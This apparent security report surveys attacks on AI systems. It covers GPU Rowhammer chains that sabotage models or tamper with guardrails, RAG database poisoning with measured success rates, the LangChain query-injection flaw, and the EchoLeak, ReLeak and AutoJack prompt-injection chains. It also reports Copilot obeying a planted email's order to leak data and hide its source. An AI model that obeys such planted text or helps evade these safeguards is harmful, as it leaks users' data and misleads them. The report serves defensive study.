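The other two attacks differ mainly in how they place the tables. GDDRHammer took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials, including the step from the GPU to the CPU's memory. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, attacked the page directory, the table one level up that lists the page tables, and made it point to a counterfeit page table. It also produced more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, an ordinary desktop card.

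### What the attacker can do to AI models

An attacker with write access to the GPU's memory can change the code that runs a model instead of its weights. Lin and colleagues altered a single branch, an instruction that determines which code runs next, in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories.

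Lin and colleagues searched the library's 5,436 candidate branches using only one model, but the branch they found ruined all five. They had first made 1,000 random attempts, which found nothing suitable. They then searched systematically, disabling large blocks of code and narrowing down the ones that mattered, and this took less than two hours.

The researchers call this attack stealthy because checking the model's weights would reveal nothing wrong and the running time changed by less than 7%. The cause is therefore hard to detect, but anyone who looked at the model's answers would notice the effect. A subtler change, such as one that affected only certain inputs, would be more worrying, but they did not demonstrate one. The result also applies only to image classifiers, although heise online's *GPUBreach*, an early news report, describes it as a fall in the accuracy of language models.

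In an experiment on stealing language models, Lin and colleagues copied the memory of a GPU that was running a model with about 16 GB of weights. The copying took around a minute and a half. They could tell whether the model was a version of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma by comparing simple statistics for each layer with those of known models. They did not rebuild a working copy of the model.

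A working copy of the model would give an attacker the weights that the suffix search in *Cascade* requires. But an attacker who can already write to the GPU's memory may have quicker ways to get a forbidden answer.

### From the GPU to the operating system

A GPU can also read and write the computer's main memory without going through the CPU. Each page-table entry has a setting for whether the address is in the GPU's memory or main memory, and an attacker who controls the table can change it. On a computer with no further protection, the attacker can then access everything in main memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge both work this way.

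A hardware component called the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) should prevent this by limiting the memory a device can reach. According to Schneier's account, computers often come with it switched off. When it is on, the GPU can reach only the parts of main memory that the operating system has set aside for it, and neither GDDRHammer nor GeForge can take over the machine.

GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU and its driver exchange messages through shared buffers in main memory. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to these buffers, and it does not check what the GPU writes. The driver trusts the messages because they normally come from a small management processor on the GPU that runs NVIDIA's firmware. Once an attacker controls the page tables, an ordinary GPU program can also write messages to these buffers.

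Each message includes its own length, and the driver copies that much data into a fixed-size buffer without checking whether it fits. A forged message with too large a length overwrites the memory after the buffer, including a stored address that the driver will soon write to. The attacker replaces this address with one of their choice, and the driver, which runs with the full rights of the operating system, writes four bytes there. Lin and colleagues used those four bytes to change the recorded owner of their program to root, the administrator account, which has full control of the machine.

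| Link in GPUBreach | What it gives the attacker | Where the weakness lies |
|---|---|---|
| Delay when memory is full | Knowledge of when the driver creates page tables | Side channel |
| Freed page at the right moment | A page table on a weak cell | Predictable driver behaviour |
| Rowhammer | A changed address in the table | Hardware fault |
| Second page table at that address | Access to all GPU memory | Predictable driver behaviour |
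| Entry that points to main memory | Access to the driver's message buffers | Normal feature of the GPU |
| Message with a false length | A write anywhere in the operating system's core | Software bug |
| Changed owner of the program | Root | Consequence of the write |

Only one of these links is a hardware fault. The software bug does not depend on Rowhammer, so any other method of taking over the GPU's memory should work just as well. Lin and colleagues confirmed the software half of the chain on two other GPUs, where they had to simulate the bit flips. They also found dozens of other places where the driver uses data from the GPU without checking it.

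The full chain needs one more gadget than Lin and colleagues built, a way to find where in memory the operating system keeps the record to be changed. Operating systems randomise such locations to make attacks harder. Lin and colleagues reasonably assume that the attacker has found the location through another side channel, and they cite earlier work that did this.

An attacker with root access to one machine in a compound AI system controls every component on it. The attacker could switch off a guardrail, rewrite the retrieval database or read every user's requests. Components on other machines would be safe at first, though the attacker might find passwords for them.

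### How GPUThor gets past error correction

The attacks of April 2026 all assumed that ECC was off. Many owners leave it off because on these cards it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised owners to turn ECC on, and doing so stopped the attacks known at the time.

The code appears to add one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data. When the GPU reads the data, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of differences shows which bit it was, and the hardware corrects it. Two flips normally produce a pattern that matches no single bit, so the hardware detects the error but cannot correct it. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single flip of a different bit. The hardware then flips that bit, which was correct, leaving four wrong bits, and treats the data as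 correct.

NVIDIA has not published its error-correcting code, so Lin and colleagues worked out this layout in the GPUThor study from the errors they caused. Guaranteeing that every double flip in 16 bytes is detected takes nine check bits, and one byte has only eight, so either the real layout is slightly different or a few double flips also look like single ones.

GPUThor defeats the error-correcting code by causing far more flips. Earlier attacks activated decoy rows about as often as the rows that did the damage. Favouring the damaging rows was difficult because a GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row into one. Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the requests separate. They also found that the memory's built-in defence acts much less often than researchers had assumed, which left more time to hammer the rows each time before it acted.

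| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | What the attacker gained | IOMMU | ECC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Less accurate models | Not involved | Off |
| GeForge | 18 | Root | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root | On | Off |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | All of main memory | Off | Off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root | On for a triple flip, off for double flips | On |

On four workstation card models, GPUThor caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per GB. In the memory that Lin and colleagues tested, 387 of the 16-byte blocks had two flips and two blocks had three. Both blocks with three flips were on the A5000, the most vulnerable card.

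These numbers are close to what random flips would produce. N flips spread at random over B blocks should produce about N²/(2B) double flips and N³/(6B²) triple flips. The A5000 had 94,389 flips in about 16.8 million blocks, which gives 265 double flips and 0.5 triple flips, and the real counts were 306 and two. Because double flips grow with the square of the total and triple flips with its cube, ECC can look very safe until an attack causes more flips. At GDDRHammer's rate, the same formula gives only 0.002 double flips in the part of the A6000 that Lin and colleagues tested.

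They then turned ECC on, which they could do only on their own A6000, and found 94 double flips and one triple flip. The triple flip was in a usable position and the hardware did not detect it, so they could continue as in GPUBreach and gain root access with the IOMMU on.

Double flips can also be exploited, which is more surprising because the hardware detects them and the driver then shuts down every program on the GPU. The shutdown takes about 10 milliseconds, and until then the GPU keeps using the corrupted page table. An attacker who has put the second page table in place beforehand can become root in less than one millisecond. The shutdown delay is too short for GPUBreach's forged messages, so the double-flip attack works only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were suitable.

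Preparation took about four days, mostly because the attacker has to find the weak cells one at a time without setting off a shutdown. The attack itself took less than two minutes. Without ECC, preparation and attack together took about a minute, compared with almost 22 hours for the same attack using GPUHammer's method on the A6000.

The result with the IOMMU on rests on only one triple flip on one card. By the random estimate, four banks of an A6000 would contain only about 0.03 triple flips, so Lin and colleagues were probably lucky to find one. All 384 banks would contain two or three, but searching them one at a time, at a day per bank, would take more than a year. Triple flips should be easier to find on the A5000, but Lin and colleagues could not turn on ECC on that card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore overstates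 the findings by reporting root access with ECC enabled on all four cards.

An attacker who only wants to cause crashes has a much easier job. Lin and colleagues could trigger a detected double flip on the A6000 about once an hour, and each one shuts down the GPU until somebody resets it. They estimate that a cloud machine under this attack would be out of service more than a fifth of the time. In a pipeline that fails open, crashing the GPU that runs the query enhancer could also be the first step of a jailbreak.

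### What the flip rates mean for a guardrail

GPUThor's bit-flip counts let us estimate how hard it would be to corrupt a guardrail's copy of a request in GPU memory. One GB contains about 8.59 billion bits, so at 114,488 flips per GB, about one bit in 75,000 can flip. On the A5000, about one bit in 23,000 can flip.

If the attacker cannot choose where the request sits in memory, the chance of flipping the one bit that changes a trigger word is about one in 75,000. For an inflated mask entry, again with 200 usable bits, the chance is about one in 375, twice the estimate for DDR5 main memory. These estimates are optimistic, because a weak cell flips only if it already holds the right value. Of the 379 flips that Hu and colleagues recorded on one card, 347 were from 0 to 1.

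As in main memory, the attacker would have to get the request stored in a weak cell. GPUBreach does this with a page table, which stays in place so that its attacker can check whether the flip worked and try again if it didn't. A guardrail's input does not stay in place for such retries.

Timing alone might not rule the attack out. The weakest cells flipped after about 12,300 activations, which would take less than 4 milliseconds at GPUThor's highest rate. The small size of a request may be a bigger problem. A request is only a few hundred numbers long, so the GPU probably keeps it in its on-chip cache, where Rowhammer has no effect.

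An attacker with a program on the guardrail's GPU would do better to target a page table first. The resulting write access to all GPU memory would let the attacker overwrite the request or the guardrail's verdict as often as necessary, without any more bit flips. Nobody has demonstrated this on a guardrail, but Lin and colleagues did something similar with encryption keys that stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and their program caught the key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. A guardrail probably takes much longer than 0.6 milliseconds to classify a request, so the attacker should have a better chance.

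On a vulnerable GPU, the attack chain in *Cascade* could therefore skip its least certain step, flipping a bit in the request at the right moment. The attacker still has to get a program onto the same GPU as the guardrail, because the GPU attacks assume that access.

### Which machines are at risk

Hu and colleagues tested 17 RTX A6000 cards for Rowhammer and got bit flips on 16. The most vulnerable of those had about 17 times as many flips per GB as the least vulnerable. They got no flips on eight cards from the next generation, Ada.

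GPUThor also failed on every Ada card that Lin and colleagues tried, including one with GDDR6X memory, and on the A30, which has high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They report flips on all four Ampere workstation cards they studied closely, but an appendix lists no flips on two other Ampere GPUs, the A10 and a laptop RTX 3080. So an Ampere card is not necessarily vulnerable. But these extra tests covered only 1 GB of memory per GPU, and a card that resists this way of hammering might not resist another.

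The result for HBM matters most for AI, because the large GPUs that run the biggest models in data centres generally use it. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research that found Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips, so HBM is not immune in principle. But flipping bits is easier with laboratory equipment than with a program running on a GPU, and none of these teams has flipped bits in HBM with such a program. For now, the attacks mainly threaten workstations and smaller models on cheaper cloud GPUs.

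A cloud customer who shares a vulnerable GPU with other customers may be able to run code on it, and so may a malicious program already on a workstation. Anyone else, including a person who only types into a chatbot, would first need another gadget, such as a flaw in one of the system's tools that lets outsiders run code.

Google paid the GPUBreach team a $600 reward. heise online compares this with the $43,000 that serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser sometimes earn and concludes that Google does not consider the danger particularly high. That may be right, but the amount could also reflect which GPUs Google rents out.

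### Repairing the links

The easiest repair would be to have the driver copy each message from the GPU to a private buffer and check the length and other values before using them. This would block the route through the IOMMU to root. It would not protect anything in the GPU's own memory, so the attacker could still steal or sabotage a model.

Keeping page tables physically apart from data would break the chain earlier, since the attacker could no longer hammer the rows next to them. This is difficult because GDDR6 chips do not arrange their rows in address order. Hu and colleagues found that hammering could flip bits in rows up to 15 places away by address, so a gap of one or two rows would not be enough. Separating the page tables would also do nothing to protect model weights.

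A stronger error-correcting code would make undetected flips rarer, but it would take more memory and time than the current one, and GPUThor shows how quickly a better attack can use up a safety margin. A message authentication code, a short checksum calculated with a secret key, is better suited to defending against a deliberate attacker because changed data will almost certainly fail the check, however many bits have flipped. Lin and colleagues say that putting such codes on page-table entries would stop GPUBreach completely. An attacker could presumably still cause crashes, because the GPU would have to reject the damaged table.

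Per-row activation counting deals with the hardware fault itself. The memory counts how often each row is opened, and it recharges the neighbouring rows before they lose too much charge. Decoys do not defeat this defence, because every row has its own counter. It requires new memory chips and support from the rest of the system. The DDR5 and GDDR6 standards already include a command that gives the memory extra time for this recharging, but Hu and colleagues cite studies showing that CPUs with DDR5 do not issue it.

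Owners of existing cards have fewer options. NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, the company recommends ECC, the IOMMU, monitoring of memory errors and restrictions on untrusted programs. Using ECC and the IOMMU together is worthwhile because the only attack known to defeat both needed a rare triple flip. Monitoring should also help, since days of hammering cause many corrected errors, although Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

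OSG (2026), a consortium that provides computing for researchers, told its members that GPUThor has no CVE because Rowhammer is a general weakness of memory chips rather than a flaw in one product. A company that searches the CVE catalogue for its weak points would therefore miss this one.

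## A database flaw that lets an outsider plant false knowledge

Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the right machine. An attacker who just wants an AI system to give a false answer may only need to add a few sentences to the database it searches, because the model often bases its answer on whatever the search finds.

An outsider normally cannot write to a company's private database. In *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues propose getting around this by exploiting a flaw in LangChain that lets a user's question change the data. Other researchers have shown that planted texts work and that the flaw is real, but *Cascade* reports no test of the two together.

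### How a planted text gets into an answer

The retriever, the part of the software that does the searching, ranks stored texts by how well their lists of numbers match the question's. If f(Q) is the list for the question Q and g(T) is the list for a text T, the score may be

score(Q, T) = Σᵢ f(Q)ᵢ g(T)ᵢ.

A high score usually means that the text and the question are about the same topic, but it does not measure whether the text is true. The software passes the k best-scoring texts to the model, and k is often five.

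In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever must rank it among the top k texts for the target question, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer. To meet the second condition, a language model writes a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. To meet the first, the attacker puts the target question in front of the passage. Repeating the question makes the text closely resemble it, so the attacker needs no access to the retriever. In one example, the passage describes Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI.

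Zou and colleagues planted five such texts for each target question in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in three collections. In the first, Natural Questions, both conditions mattered. Planting only the passage worked 69% of the time, and planting only the question worked 3% of the time, because the retriever found it but it gave the model no information.

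The system retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the model often saw nothing else. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. Later tests with a single planted text show that this is probably too strict, but correct texts do make the attack much less successful. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured a 62% attack success rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. The rate fell to 11% when they added more texts containing the right answers to the database, and to 3% when they added still more.

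This protection depends on the subject. An encyclopedia may state a well-known fact in dozens of places, but a company's travel policy may appear in only one document.

### Newer models and better texts

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, allowed the attacker only one planted text of at most 100 words. They tested eight models on 100 questions from each of three collections, all of which the system had answered correctly before the attack. Besides the plain PoisonedRAG text, they tried one that presents the false answer as a recent update, one that gives the model a direct instruction, and their own, which names the correct answer and explains it away as a common mistake. These are some of the success rates on Natural Questions:

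| Model | False answer stated | Presented as an update | Direct instruction | Correct answer denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 77% | 50% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 41% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 82% | 92% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 76% | 54% | 44% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 followed a planted instruction far more often than the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 resisted most of the texts fairly well, but the supposed update succeeded against it 69% to 91% of the time, depending on the collection. This weakness is hard to remove through training because developers add retrieval partly so that a model will favor fresh information over what it learned in training.

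Attack success rates in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) vary just as widely, from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4. There were only 15 attack scenarios, however, so these rates represent seven and fourteen successes.

Most of these success rates include any response that contains the false answer, even one that rejects it, such as "some sources say 24, but the correct number is 23". Zou and colleagues found similar rates when they checked their results by hand, but they were checking short answers from older models. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) separate answers that merely mention the false claim from those that endorse it, and report that the choice of criterion can change which defence ranks best.

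### Defences that leave the planted text in place

A query enhancer offers little protection. When Zou and colleagues had a model reword each question before the search, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%, because a reworded question still has nearly the same meaning. Perplexity filters do no better, since a language model wrote the planted passage and it reads like ordinary prose. A wrong hotel allowance also contains nothing that a guardrail against dangerous content is designed to block.

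Other defences compare the retrieved texts with one another or with the model's existing knowledge. TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and filters out suspicious ones, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5% in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Zhurekbay and colleagues used the same model and question collection but planted only one text, and TrustRAG cut the attack's success rate only from 49% to 43%. This is probably because a single planted text does not form the conspicuous group that several similar ones do.

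RobustRAG has the model answer from separate groups of passages and then takes a vote, so the other answers can outvote one based on a single planted text. It kept the success rate of every attack in the *DenialRAG* tests to 44% or less. AstuteRAG, which asks the model to reconcile the passages with its own knowledge, reduced the update attack's success rate from 82% to 4% on GPT-5.2 but only from 83% to 66% on GPT-5-mini. The defence tests did not include GPT-5.5.

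A system with a low attack rate can still give wrong answers. With RobustRAG, the system in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker's answer to 31% of the questions and the correct one to 43%, so about a quarter of the responses were neither. Dahal and Xiong found that defences can make a system give the attacker's answer when it otherwise would not have.

### Who can write to the database

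All of these experiments assume that the attacker can add text to the database or to a source it copies. This is realistic for a system that copies public pages, because anyone can put up a website. Zou and colleagues also cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They suggest that an insider could add text to a company's internal documents.

A remote attacker who can only send questions to the assistant has neither option. This is where Banerjee and colleagues bring in CVE-2024-8309, a flaw in a LangChain component called GraphCypherQAChain. The component lets people put questions in ordinary language to a graph database, which stores items such as employees and projects together with the relationships between them. It works in four steps:

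1. The user types a question.
2. LangChain inserts the question into a prompt that asks a model to write a database query.
3. LangChain sends the model's query to the database, using the application's own username and password.
4. A model turns the result into an answer.

The flaw is in the third step, where LangChain runs the query without checking what it does. If the user asks for a change instead of a fact, the model writes a command to make it, and the database carries it out. Keysight's *CVE-2024-8309* (2025) describes a reproduction in which one plain request deleted every record from a small test database. The demonstration in Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting langchain-community package* (2024) is more relevant to planting false knowledge because it creates a new record.

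Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Leading to SQL Injection in GraphCypherQAChain* makes clear that the injected commands are in Cypher, the query language of the Neo4j graph database, although security advisories call the flaw SQL injection. Programmers can normally prevent injection by fixing the command in advance and leaving gaps only for the user's data. Here the model is supposed to write the whole command, so programmers can't fix any of it in advance.

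The same weakness affects applications that use real SQL. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) examined web applications built on LangChain with seven language models and found them highly susceptible. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, explain that the chatbot in that study had permission to run any kind of command on any table, even though the attacker was an ordinary web user. Telling the model in its prompt not to delete or change data was not reliable, because the attacker could override the rule with prompt injection.

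### Which versions are affected and what the fix does

The official entry, NVD's *CVE-2024-8309 Detail*, lists only LangChain version 0.2.5 as affected. OSV's *GHSA-45pg-36p6-83v9* (2024) lists every version of the langchain package before 0.2.0 and versions 0.2.0 to 0.2.18 of a companion package, langchain-community. A company that checked only for version 0.2.5 could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

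The fix, in version 0.2.19 of langchain-community, does not make the queries safe. It prevents the component from starting unless the developer sets an option called "allow_dangerous_requests". According to Keysight, developers can also add their own check on each query. A developer whose application stops working after the update may simply set the option and carry on. LangChain's current documentation, *GraphCypherQAChain*, still warns that the component may delete or change data if a user prompts it to, and advises developers to restrict the database account.

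This makes the flaw hard to grade. The US standards institute NIST scored it 9.8 out of 10, while huntr, the bug-reporting platform that registered it, gave it 4.9. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* rates the impact as low because the documentation already told developers to restrict access and because an attacker needs an application that accepts outside input. Both positions are defensible, since the danger depends on how the software is set up. An application with a public chat window and an unrestricted database account is at serious risk, but an attacker cannot plant anything if the account is read-only.

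This link therefore depends on whether the account has write access more than on chance, unlike a bit flip. If the account can write, an attacker may reword the request until the model complies.

### From the graph to the documents

Banerjee and colleagues devote one paragraph to combining this flaw with PoisonedRAG and give no success rate. They also don't mention that the two attacks may target different databases. The flaw gives access to a graph database, while PoisonedRAG works only if its text is in the store that the retriever searches. If the company keeps its documents outside the graph database, the injected command cannot reach them.

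Some companies also use Neo4j to store passages of text, along with the lists of numbers used to retrieve them. Even then, the retriever couldn't find a new passage until some program computed its list. Changing the text of an existing document might be easier, because its old list could keep it near the top of the results.

Write access of this kind would give an attacker more power than Zou and colleagues assumed. Their attacker could only add texts, which had to compete with the correct ones. An attacker who can also delete or overwrite records can remove the correct texts, including the extra ones that protected the system in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

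The attacker may not need PoisonedRAG. If the assistant answers questions from the graph, changing a value there changes the answer for everyone who later asks about it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a related attack on a job-listing chatbot, in which a planted record contained an instruction for the model to answer that there were no openings. Here one database holds both the facts and the planted text, and later users can become victims by asking an ordinary question.

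### Assistants with more access than the attacker

In the LangChain flaw, the database runs an outsider's command because it arrives from a trusted application. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone else can use its authority in this way. *Cascade* mentions ConfusedPilot, a related attack that several of the same researchers published in 2024. It exploits badly set permissions to spread misinformation through assistants that retrieve company documents.

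An employee can plant false information without exploiting a software bug. Suppose a junior employee cannot edit the official travel policy but can share files with the whole company. The employee shares a file with a false hotel allowance, and the assistant retrieves it when a manager asks about hotels. The manager, who may never have opened the file, receives its contents as the assistant's answer, perhaps mixed with material from documents the junior employee is not allowed to see.

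Banerjee and colleagues say that access controls mitigate ConfusedPilot. Controls on reading are not enough to stop the attack, because the manager is allowed to read the false file. The assistant would also have to check who wrote a document and whether that person has any authority over the subject. If the planted text contained instructions as well as false facts, it could make the assistant use the manager's access to leak data, as happens with prompt injection through email and web pages.

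### The redirected agent

In the abstract of *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues say they demonstrated a second attack, in which a changed knowledge database makes an agent send sensitive user data to a malicious application. The paper contains no experiment on this attack. It does not name a target system, report a success rate or describe the malicious application. The attack in its paragraph on PoisonedRAG leads to misinformation, not stolen data, and another passage says only that a privileged attacker could hijack an agent's list of tools.

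The idea is plausible. An employee asks the agent to book a hotel in Oslo, and the agent looks up the company's booking service in the database. An attacker has planted an entry that lists their own service instead, so the agent sends it the employee's name, travel dates and perhaps a passport number. The employee might even get a real booking and notice nothing.

This attack works only if the agent chooses its tools based on retrieved text, can reach an unfamiliar service, and sends the data without asking the user. PoisonedRAG succeeded against agents in 52% to 72% of tests, but those agents only searched documents and answered questions. AgentPoison, an earlier attack, is closer evidence because it planted entries in an agent's memory and could trigger particular tool calls. Zhang and colleagues reproduced it with high success rates. None of these results shows private data reaching an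 attacker's application.

### Where the chain breaks

The easiest defence is a read-only database account. An injected command to add, change or delete a record then fails, whatever the model has written. LangChain's *Add security warning to experimental `SQLDatabaseChain` class*, a developers' note on a similar component for SQL, calls withholding permissions the most reliable method, because the database enforces the rule. The account should also be limited to the records the user may see, since read-only access can still expose the whole customer list to a stranger. If an assistant has to save things such as calendar entries, it can use a separate function that accepts only a date and a title.

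Keeping documents in a separate store blocks the next step of the attack if the store requires its own password and the query-writing component does not have that password. An attacker could still falsify the graph or table that the component can access.

Neither measure helps if the false text arrives through a legitimate route, such as a shared file or a copied web page. Reviewing new entries is meant to catch such text. Banerjee and colleagues write that in modern systems, administrators or language models verify entries against outside sources, which the paper calls grounding. This should easily catch a false claim about who runs OpenAI. It is less likely to catch a false internal policy, because no outside source exists for it, so the reviewer has to check the author instead.

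Reviewing documents at upload does not stop this attack, because an injected command writes directly to the database and no reviewer sees the new text. As a defense, the reviewing software could attach a message authentication code to each approved document, and the retriever could discard any document whose code is missing or wrong. This works only if the database account cannot access the secret key. The codes would also expose changes to approved documents, but not deletions.

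Changing how the search works is less dependable. In *Semantic Chameleon*, combining the usual comparison of meanings with a second search method reduced one attack's retrieval success from 38% to zero. Keyword matching, a common choice for the second method, would probably do little against PoisonedRAG, whose texts contain the exact words of the question.

Administrators can also block this redirection by limiting the agent to a fixed list of approved services stored outside the knowledge database. A planted entry could still recommend the attacker's booking site, but the agent could not send anything to it.

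## Untrusted text that makes an assistant leak data or run code

Text planted by an outsider can put false facts in an assistant's answers. It can also trigger actions the outsider has no right to take, because many assistants can load images, open web pages and start programs. In 2025, researchers used an email to make Microsoft's office assistant send out private data. In 2026, Microsoft researchers built a web page that ran a program on a developer's computer when an AI agent on that computer opened the page.

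### EchoLeak: an email that sends out company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving text from their emails, files, chats and internal websites. Only employees can question it, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may later retrieve that email together with confidential documents.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the security research team Aim Labs used an email to make Copilot leak data. EchoLeak is "zero-click" because the victim never has to open the email or follow a link. The attack does require the victim to ask Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the email.

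The PoisonedRAG attackers knew the target question and could copy it into their text. Aim Labs did not know what an employee would ask, so the team wrote one long email about many topics. Retrieval software usually cuts a long text into pieces and stores a separate list of numbers for each, so different pieces match different questions. One piece was headed as a guide to employee onboarding and another as a guide to leave of absence, but all of them contained the same instructions. As an invented example, if each of twenty pieces matched a different 2% of an employee's questions, together they would match 40%. Ravia reports that the method worked for various topics but gives no success rate.

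Microsoft had four safeguards that should have prevented a leak or exposed it.

The first was a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections and keep them away from Copilot's language model. The Aim Labs email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Such an email is hard for a classifier to catch because ordinary work emails often contain instructions too. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real prompt injections for developers to train a classifier on.

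To get data out, the attackers used the email to tell Copilot to pick the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the end of a web address on their server. When a browser requests an address, it sends the whole address to the server, so the attackers could read the information in the server's log.

Copilot's second safeguard removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text. Markdown also allows a label in the text with the address on a separate line, and Copilot left these links in place. The employee would still have had to click on one. Images can be written in the same alternative way, and browsers fetch them automatically, so using an image removed the need for a click.

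The third safeguard was Copilot's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The attackers' server was not on the list, but several Microsoft services were, and some of those will fetch content from another address on request. Aim Labs first found a SharePoint function that did this, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attackers' site. A Teams function had no such condition. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request to the attackers' server with the secret still in the address.

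Finally, Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have led the employee to the strange email. The attacker wrote in the email that its recipient should never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed this instruction.

All four safeguards checked for particular signs of an attack, but none enforced the rule that text from outside the company should not decide what happens to text from inside it. Ravia calls the attack's breach of this rule an "LLM scope violation" and compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it.

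EchoLeak could leak only what was already in the model's input, such as the conversation so far and the documents that Copilot had retrieved for the employee's question, so the attackers could not request a specific file. The leak could still be very damaging if the question was about a merger or somebody's salary.

### A real product with no known victims

Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. Any company using Copilot was probably at risk, but the only people known to have used the exploit are the researchers who found it. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both published it on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers.

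The flaw has a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, which is unusual for a flaw in a hosted service that customers cannot patch themselves. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two severity scores for it, 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10. Ravia writes that no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

Sources disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered prompt injection theoretical before it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which a model puts private data into a link. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that EchoLeak avoided the limitations of earlier attacks, which either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only certain data.

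Reddy and Gujral also provide a table of which defences would have stopped which steps. The table is weak evidence because they worked only from published material and ran no experiments, although a sentence about it refers to "our tests". For example, they credit a strict content security policy with closing the route through Teams. But Microsoft already had a policy that blocked unknown domains, and the data left through an approved one. A stricter policy would have helped only if it had blocked that Teams function.

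### What the repair left in place

Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot began to strip embedded images and links in the alternative notation from incoming external content. This blocks one step in the attack chain, but an email could still describe an address in a form the filter does not recognise, and Copilot could assemble it.

They also report new options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. This comes much closer to removing the mechanism, because the model cannot follow instructions in an email it never receives. But it also cannot summarise a customer's emailed complaint, so many companies would probably not want to use these options everywhere.

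Two later sets of attacks show that the mechanism still worked. In June 2026, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes an attack chain against the enterprise version of Copilot. The attack needs one click on a link containing instructions for Copilot. It then exploits a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first, to get the attacker's content into the displayed page. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the data left through Bing because Bing could be made to fetch an outside address. Bing was on the list of approved image domains that Ravia had published a year earlier.

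In December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click chains. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a return to the same product one year later. The chains again began with an email that the employee did not have to open. According to NEXO CAUSAL's *ReLeak* (2026), one chain put the data in an image address and sent it out through Bing.

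The other two attacks used a saved file's link and code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft had documented that a sandbox, an isolated area for running programs, blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made".

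A product like Copilot has many features that can contact another server, and a defender who blocks them one at a time has to find them all.

### AutoJack: a web page that starts a program

AutoGen Studio is a web interface for trying out AI agents built with AutoGen, a Microsoft Research framework. Developers run it on their own computers. A development version could start helper programs that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, a chain of three flaws that let a web page make AutoGen Studio start any program the attacker chose.

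AutoGen Studio accepted MCP connections only if their stated origin was "localhost", a computer's name for itself. This standard defence blocks connections from a hostile page that a developer opens in an ordinary browser, because the browser gives the page's site as the origin. According to Microsoft, the check did not stop a page that an agent had opened on the same computer.

The second flaw was that AutoGen Studio's central login check skipped MCP connections. The designers expected the MCP code to do its own checking, but nobody had written that part. A developer who turned on logins would have protected most of AutoGen Studio but not this connection.

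The third flaw was that the connection request could include a command, which AutoGen Studio ran without checking that it started an MCP helper.

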